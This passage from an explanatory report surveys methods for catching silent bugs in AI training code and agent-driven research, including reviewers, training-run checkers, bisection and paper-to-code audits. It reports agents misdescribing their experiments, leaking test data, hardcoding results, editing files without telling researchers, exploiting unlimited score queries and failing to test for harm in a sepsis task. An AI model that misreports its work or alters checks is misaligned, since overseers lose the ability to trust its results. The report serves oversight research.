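$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^8 \approx 60\%$$

They caught 30% and flagged 16% of the correct functions. Adding reviewers that argue with one another does not always help. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The paper reports that a single practical test ended its most instructive failure, which critical reviewers had not been able to stop.

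A model reviewing its own code may miss problems for the same reasons it created them. Dong's results are consistent with this but do not prove it. On the scientific problems with the improved instructions, the model that had written the code flagged about 26% of the faulty solutions and 18% of the correct ones, so its objections carried little information. A model from another company flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 36% of the correct ones, but the first model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one, and the other may simply have been a better reviewer. On the short functions, a stronger model from the same company as the code's author blocked far fewer faulty functions than the outside model did. When Dong counted every comment instead of only the serious objections, the stronger model caught more than the outside model, because it had noticed many of the problems but rated them as minor.

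Human and AI reviewers also miss some of the same bugs. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. If the two kinds of reviewer made independent mistakes, these rates would be about equal. Using both is still worthwhile, since humans alone caught half of the bugs and the two together would have caught 82.1%. Some regressions, like the caching bug in Claude Code, get past both.

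The most independent pair of checks in these studies was a conventional program and an AI reviewer. Dong planted faults in 140 datasets. The program, which compared the data with its documentation, flagged 92, and the AI reviewer flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the roughly 114 expected if their misses were independent. These were artificial faults in data, so the result may not carry over to regressions in code. But it suggests that a team with an AI reviewer would gain more from adding a different kind of check, such as running the old and new versions side by side, than from more reviews by the same model.

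## Checks on training runs and research results

Checks before merging cannot find every regression, because some appear only with real data, on many processors or in combination with later changes. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 88 silent errors in model training whose causes developers had identified. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them. Hardware, including faulty drivers, caused another 12%, which no pull request review could have found.

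One of the errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that trained on 384 processors for three and a half months in 2022. Its developers had split most layers across processors but kept identical copies of a few small ones. A bug in the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, limited the size of updates to these small layers on the first processor only, so the copies diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the bug after 10 days, while investigating another problem. They needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

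### Checking a model before training

Some faults show up on a single batch of data. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, packaged 18 checks that usually take about a second in total and test properties that nearly every healthy model has. For example:

- A classifier that has learned nothing should give each of its $C$ classes about the same probability, so its first loss should be close to $\ln C$, or 2.3 for ten classes.
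- One training step should change every weight that is meant to train and no weight that the programmer has frozen.
- Replacing one example in a batch should not change the model's answers for the others.

The last check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives every window a summary of its own image. The windows are in order of image, but the code repeated the summaries in the wrong order. With two images and two windows each:

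```python
summaries = torch.tensor([1, 2])    # one per image
summaries.repeat(2)                 # 1, 2, 1, 2 (wrong)
summaries.repeat_interleave(2)      # 1, 1, 2, 2 (right)
```

Some windows therefore received another image's summary, so the model's prediction for an image depended on which other images were in the batch. This was not visible in the loss and accuracy curves.

Gwardys tested the checks by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models from families not used to develop the tool. The tool caught 78% of the bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that tracked the loss, gradients and weights during a short training run. Over three random seeds, the tool also reported a failure on 14 of the healthy models. Five of these reports were false alarms and one came from the test setup. The other eight reports were correct, though some described behaviour that the developers had intended.

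The 78% applies only to bugs in the model, its loss or its optimizer, and most real silent bugs are elsewhere. Of 28 bugs posted on the programming site Stack Overflow, nine were silent, and only three of those were within torchtest2's scope. Of 18 silent errors published by the developers of TrainCheck, the tool described next, three were within scope. Gwardys reproduced five of these six bugs, and torchtest2 flagged all five. The silent bugs outside its scope were in training loops, data loading, compilers and communication between processors. These checks would also miss the misplaced `model.train()` in the dog-breed project, since the model was sound.

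### Learning rules from healthy runs

TrainCheck, built by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, watches the training run itself:

1. It records healthy training programs, including which functions they call and how their weights change.
2. It looks for rules that the recordings obey, such as "two copies of a weight are equal" or "the optimizer's step changes the weights".
3. It works out when each rule applies. Copies of a weight on different processors should be equal, for instance, only if the developers have not split that layer.
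4. It checks the rules continuously during a new run and reports any violation.

The third step matters because a useful rule can be false most of the time. In the recordings that produced the rule for BLOOM, weights on different processors matched in only about one comparison in 39, so a filter that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded that rule. A recording from two processors was enough to learn it.

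The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradients detected two. TrainCheck missed an error that made training stop early, because it does not track ordinary Python numbers such as the planned number of steps. The other error it missed occurred in a function outside the main training loop and corrupted a saved model.

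The 18 of 20 figure is not a general detection rate, because the researchers chose errors they could reproduce and excluded poor design choices, such as a badly chosen learning rate. They also took the healthy programs from the same frameworks as the errors. When they used five randomly chosen tutorial programs instead, TrainCheck found on average 76% of the errors it had detected before. It could not learn a rule about an unusual feature that none of the examples used.

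By the researchers' measure, the false alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had five or six example programs to learn from. A single run can still violate many rules. In one real case, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the fault and 48 were irrelevant, such as a setting whose value differed from the one in the example. The checks usually slowed training by less than 2%, but they do not work with `torch.compile`, the PyTorch compiler whose silent bugs were described earlier.

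A more basic limit is that TrainCheck treats its example programs as correct. If they had all contained the gradient-accumulation error, for example, the rules learned from them would not have revealed it.

### Comparing with a simpler version

Splitting a model across processors should not change what it computes. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check a distributed program against a version that runs on one processor, which is simpler and less likely to be wrong. Both versions start with the same weights and data. After one training step, TTrace reassembles the intermediate results from the different processors and compares them, layer by layer, with those from the single-processor version.

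Rounding keeps the results from matching exactly, since the two versions add numbers in a different order. Large models often use a number format that can be off by about 0.4% each time it rounds, and these errors grow as they pass through the layers. TTrace measures how much difference to allow by running the simple version twice, the second time with inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error. If $A$ and $B$ are the results of a layer in the two runs, the expected difference is

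$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where the double bars measure the overall size of a table of numbers. A distributed version that differs from the simple one by much more than this probably has a bug. In the examples that the researchers plotted, rounding caused differences of about the size of a single rounding error, while bugs caused differences roughly 100 times as large.

An early error spreads to every later layer. TTrace can therefore also give each layer fresh, identical inputs in both versions, so that only the faulty layer differs. The tool found all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced in NVIDIA's training software, plus three new ones. Two of the 11 scaled the loss wrongly when several processors shared the data, much like the gradient-accumulation error. For another bug, TTrace needed 54 seconds, while the loss curves took 6 hours and 40 minutes to differ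 by 3%.

TTrace needs a simple version that developers trust and that fits on one processor, so developers have to test a smaller copy of a large model. TTrace can therefore miss faults that occur only at full size, and it cannot find a mistake that both versions share. Developers also have to describe how they split each layer. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) use a more formal method, TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for splitting a model is mathematically equivalent to the model's specification.

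### Small losses that add up

A change that makes models slightly worse can pass all these checks, because it may break no rule and leave no earlier version that should match exactly. Testing each change by its effect on the final score is rarely affordable. The earlier formula for the number of runs needs a small change for a team that looks only for losses. With the same 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection, and with $d$ as the loss in standard deviations of the variation between runs, the number for each version is

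$$n \approx \frac{2(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{12.4}{d^2}$$

A loss of 0.1 standard deviations then takes about 1,240 runs of the old version and as many of the new one. But 20 such losses add up to two standard deviations, which the team can detect with four runs of each:

| Changes since the reference, each losing 0.1 | Total loss | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,240 |
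| 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4 |

Testing all 20 changes separately would take nearly 50,000 runs, whereas one comparison at the end takes eight. The team therefore benefits from keeping an old version of its code frozen and periodically comparing the current version with it. If the team compared each version only with the previous one, using four runs of each, it would detect a loss of 0.1 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

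The comparison measures the total effect, so a large improvement can hide many small losses. To detect those losses, the team can also freeze a training recipe (the model, data and settings) and run it on both the old and new code. New methods stay switched off, so any remaining difference comes from changes that should have had no effect. This tests only the parts of the code that the old recipe uses. The team also has to keep the old code running on current hardware, because otherwise the effect of a hardware change could be mistaken for the effect of a code change.

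### Finding the change responsible

Once a comparison shows a loss, the team can search for the cause by bisection, which Git automates with the `git bisect` command. Suppose the code was good before a series of 64 changes and is bad after them. The team tests the version after change 32. If that version is bad, the cause is among the first 32 changes. Otherwise, it is among the last 32. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests narrow the 64 changes to one.

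This works well for a crash, but a noisy score can send the search into the wrong half. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a bad version, a test points to the correct half 87.5% of the time on average. The chance that all six do so is

$$0.875^6 \approx 45\%$$

About 12 runs of each version at every step would raise this to 95% for a single fault that worsens the score by two standard deviations. This assumes the team sets the dividing line halfway between the good and bad scores.

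Bisection is much less useful when the loss has many small causes. If 20 changes each worsen the result by 0.1 standard deviations, the first half of the history accounts for about one standard deviation and the first quarter for about half of one. Each time the difference halves, the team needs four times as many runs to detect it. The team can therefore have enough compute to detect that its code has deteriorated but too little to identify which changes are responsible. Rereading all the suspect changes or running TTrace on them may then take fewer resources than more training.

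Faults can also interact, as the fix for the gradient-accumulation error did with the label-smoothing code. When two changes cause harm only in combination, bisection identifies the later one, even if the earlier one contains the mistake. If a later change compensates for a fault, the history can go from good to bad and back to good, and bisection may then find a different fault from the one the team is looking for.

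### Gradual rollout and rollback

A team can limit the damage from a regression by trying a change on a small share of its work first. It might run 1% of its experiments on a new version of the training library, compare their failure rates and scores with those of the rest, and expand the share only if nothing looks wrong. Otherwise, the team rolls back to the previous version.

A small trial can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one job in 200, a trial of 100 jobs has only a 39% chance of including an affected job, and even then a silent fault may go unnoticed. The caching bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a trial would have had to compare those sessions separately to detect it.

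Rolling back faulty code does not undo what it has already produced. Models trained with it keep its effects, and so do the decisions researchers based on those models. A research team therefore needs a record of which version of the code, data and settings produced each model and result. With that record, it can list every experiment that used the faulty version and repeat the important ones.

### Repeating experiments and protecting the test data

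Which errors a repeated experiment can reveal depends on what the team changes. Rerunning it with new random seeds can show whether a result was due to luck, but it won't expose bugs. To look for bugs, a team can have a second agent rebuild the program from a description of the method, then evaluate the new program with separately written code. Bertran and colleagues used a similar rebuild to test for overfitting.

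Testing on new data exposes results that an agent selected because they happened to do well on the old data. If an agent submits 100 models to a test of 1,000 questions, each model is about 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, the best score will be about three percentage points too high on average. If the agent submits only its final choice, the score will be correct on average.

Hiding the answers is therefore not enough if the agent can request unlimited scores, as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment could. A team can limit the number of submissions, report only whether a result passed, and keep a second set of questions for the final check. Once results from that set guide further work, the team needs a new one.

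### Auditing papers against their code

A paper can also misdescribe its own experiment. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that checks research reports by AI agents against the accompanying code. It lists the report's claims about methods, data, settings and results, and looks for the code behind each one. It then runs the relevant experiments and compares the results with the reported numbers. ReAgent is allowed to repair a broken file path or a missing dependency, but not to change the method.

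The researchers tested it on 188 projects from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, but excluded 92, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. They audited the other 96 by hand, with AI models suggesting possible problems, and found 28 in which the code did not support the report. In ten projects the method differed substantially from the description, and in seven, test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning. Only one project had results written directly into the code.

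Rerunning the experiments gave the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 projects. In eight of those 33, the code still did not match the claims. For example, one report in the collection credited an improvement to one technique while its code used another. A reader who tried the named technique elsewhere might find that it didn't work.

The published accuracy figures imply the following counts for the check of the code against the report, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model in each case:

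| Auditor | Inconsistent projects flagged (of 28) | Consistent projects flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit, adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

ReAgent was clearly the most useful of the three, but 16 of its 39 warnings were wrong, so a person or a second system would have to check them. Static-Audit flagged nearly everything, partly because its designers built it for a different purpose. All the projects came from one research system, and the 92 exclusions may have removed some of the worst projects.

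An audit like this also has trouble distinguishing a false result from one it cannot reproduce. In one project, ReAgent got a lower score than the one reported because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. ReAgent correctly recorded the test as blocked. Even a successful audit shows only that the code does what the report describes, so a poorly designed experiment can pass.

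### Levels of evidence for agent-written software

Readers who cannot audit a project themselves need to know how carefully its authors controlled their agents. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, proposes a scale called the PROOF Ladder, which stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Each level includes the ones below it:

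| Level | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-consistent | Version control and tests that cover most of the code |
| 2 | Published | Public data and a statement of how the authors used AI |
| 3 | Reproducible | Instructions for regenerating the results, which the authors have followed themselves |
| 4 | Traceable | A history of every file back to the raw data, with all AI prompts and a log of human steps |
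| 5 | Regenerated | A second analysis, built with a different AI agent, whose results fall within published tolerances |
| 6 | Attested | Public confirmation by independent researchers that they have regenerated the results with several agents |

Barnes, an astronomer, gives an example of what the lower levels should prevent. The second step of an analysis creates a data file that the eighth step uses. An agent later edits the second step without telling the researcher. The eighth step's result is now out of date, but no error appears because the old file is still there. Barnes's own software, vaibify, checks for such outdated results every few seconds, but it supports projects only up to level 3.

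Barnes stresses that even level 6 does not show that a result is correct, because the observations may be faulty or different agents may introduce the same bug. Nobody has yet measured whether projects at higher levels contain fewer errors.

### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents, which can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them.

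The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and one to five points with two other models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a more capable model does not reliably remove the problem.

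Each coder worked on one part, and the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. They therefore discovered fewer of its failures and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams did. That gap fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This statistical adjustment does not prove that these differences caused the gap, and it explained much less of the gap on the news task.

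Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to edit any file. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with both measures than with an ordinary team.

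The experiment measured a choice between conflicting goals, not accidental errors, and used only Claude models. But a team in which nobody runs the finished program will also miss regressions caused by interactions between its parts, so it is reasonable to make one agent responsible for testing the whole system and to let it fix what it finds.

### How long to wait before building on a new model

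Defects also come to light over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Its aims are much wider than catching software bugs, so its value does not depend on how many regressions the wait would expose.

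The wait would catch some regressions but miss others. The defects in Foresight-SWE took a median of 88 days to surface. If a constant share of the remaining defects surfaced each day, about 38% would appear within 60 days and 51% within 90. Ordinary software is an imperfect guide to the code that trains models, though. BLOOM's developers noticed their fault after 10 days, but the gradient-accumulation error lasted about three years after the first report. People would find more faults if they used the wait to run the new model and its training code under varied conditions, since many faults appear only in use.

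### A minimal scheme for an automated research loop

No study has tested a complete set of checks for a system that edits training code, runs experiments and builds on the results. The scheme below is a synthesis of methods that researchers have mostly tested separately, not an established standard:

| When | Check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before each merge | Run the old tests unchanged, review the edit and compare old and new code on inputs that should give the same result | Broken behaviour that is visible in one change |
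| Before each large training run | Check the model on one batch and compare one distributed step with a single-processor version | Faulty model code and wrong communication between processors |
| During training | Check rules learned from healthy runs | Faults that appear only with real data or hardware |
| Every 20 changes or so | Run a fixed recipe on current and frozen code, at least four times each | Small losses that add up |
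| Always | Record the versions behind every result and keep the last good one ready | Faulty code that stays in use, and results that depend on it |
| Before accepting a result | Repeat it with new seeds and score it on data that the agent cannot query freely | Luck and selection |
| Before building on a major result | Have another agent rebuild it, and audit the report against the code | Bugs that recur in every rerun, and misreported methods |
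| Throughout | Make one agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to fix it | Problems that fall between agents' tasks |

The agent that proposes a change should not be able to edit the frozen code, the rules or the final test data. Otherwise it could accidentally alter a check along with the code, and the check would still pass.

The scheme is least likely to catch a mistake that the frozen code, the healthy examples and the evaluation all share. Metamorphic tests, such as the one that splits a batch in two, can catch some of these mistakes. These tests, the one-batch checks and the single-step comparison all take little compute, so a team with limited computing power could start with them and repeat training only for the results it plans to build on.
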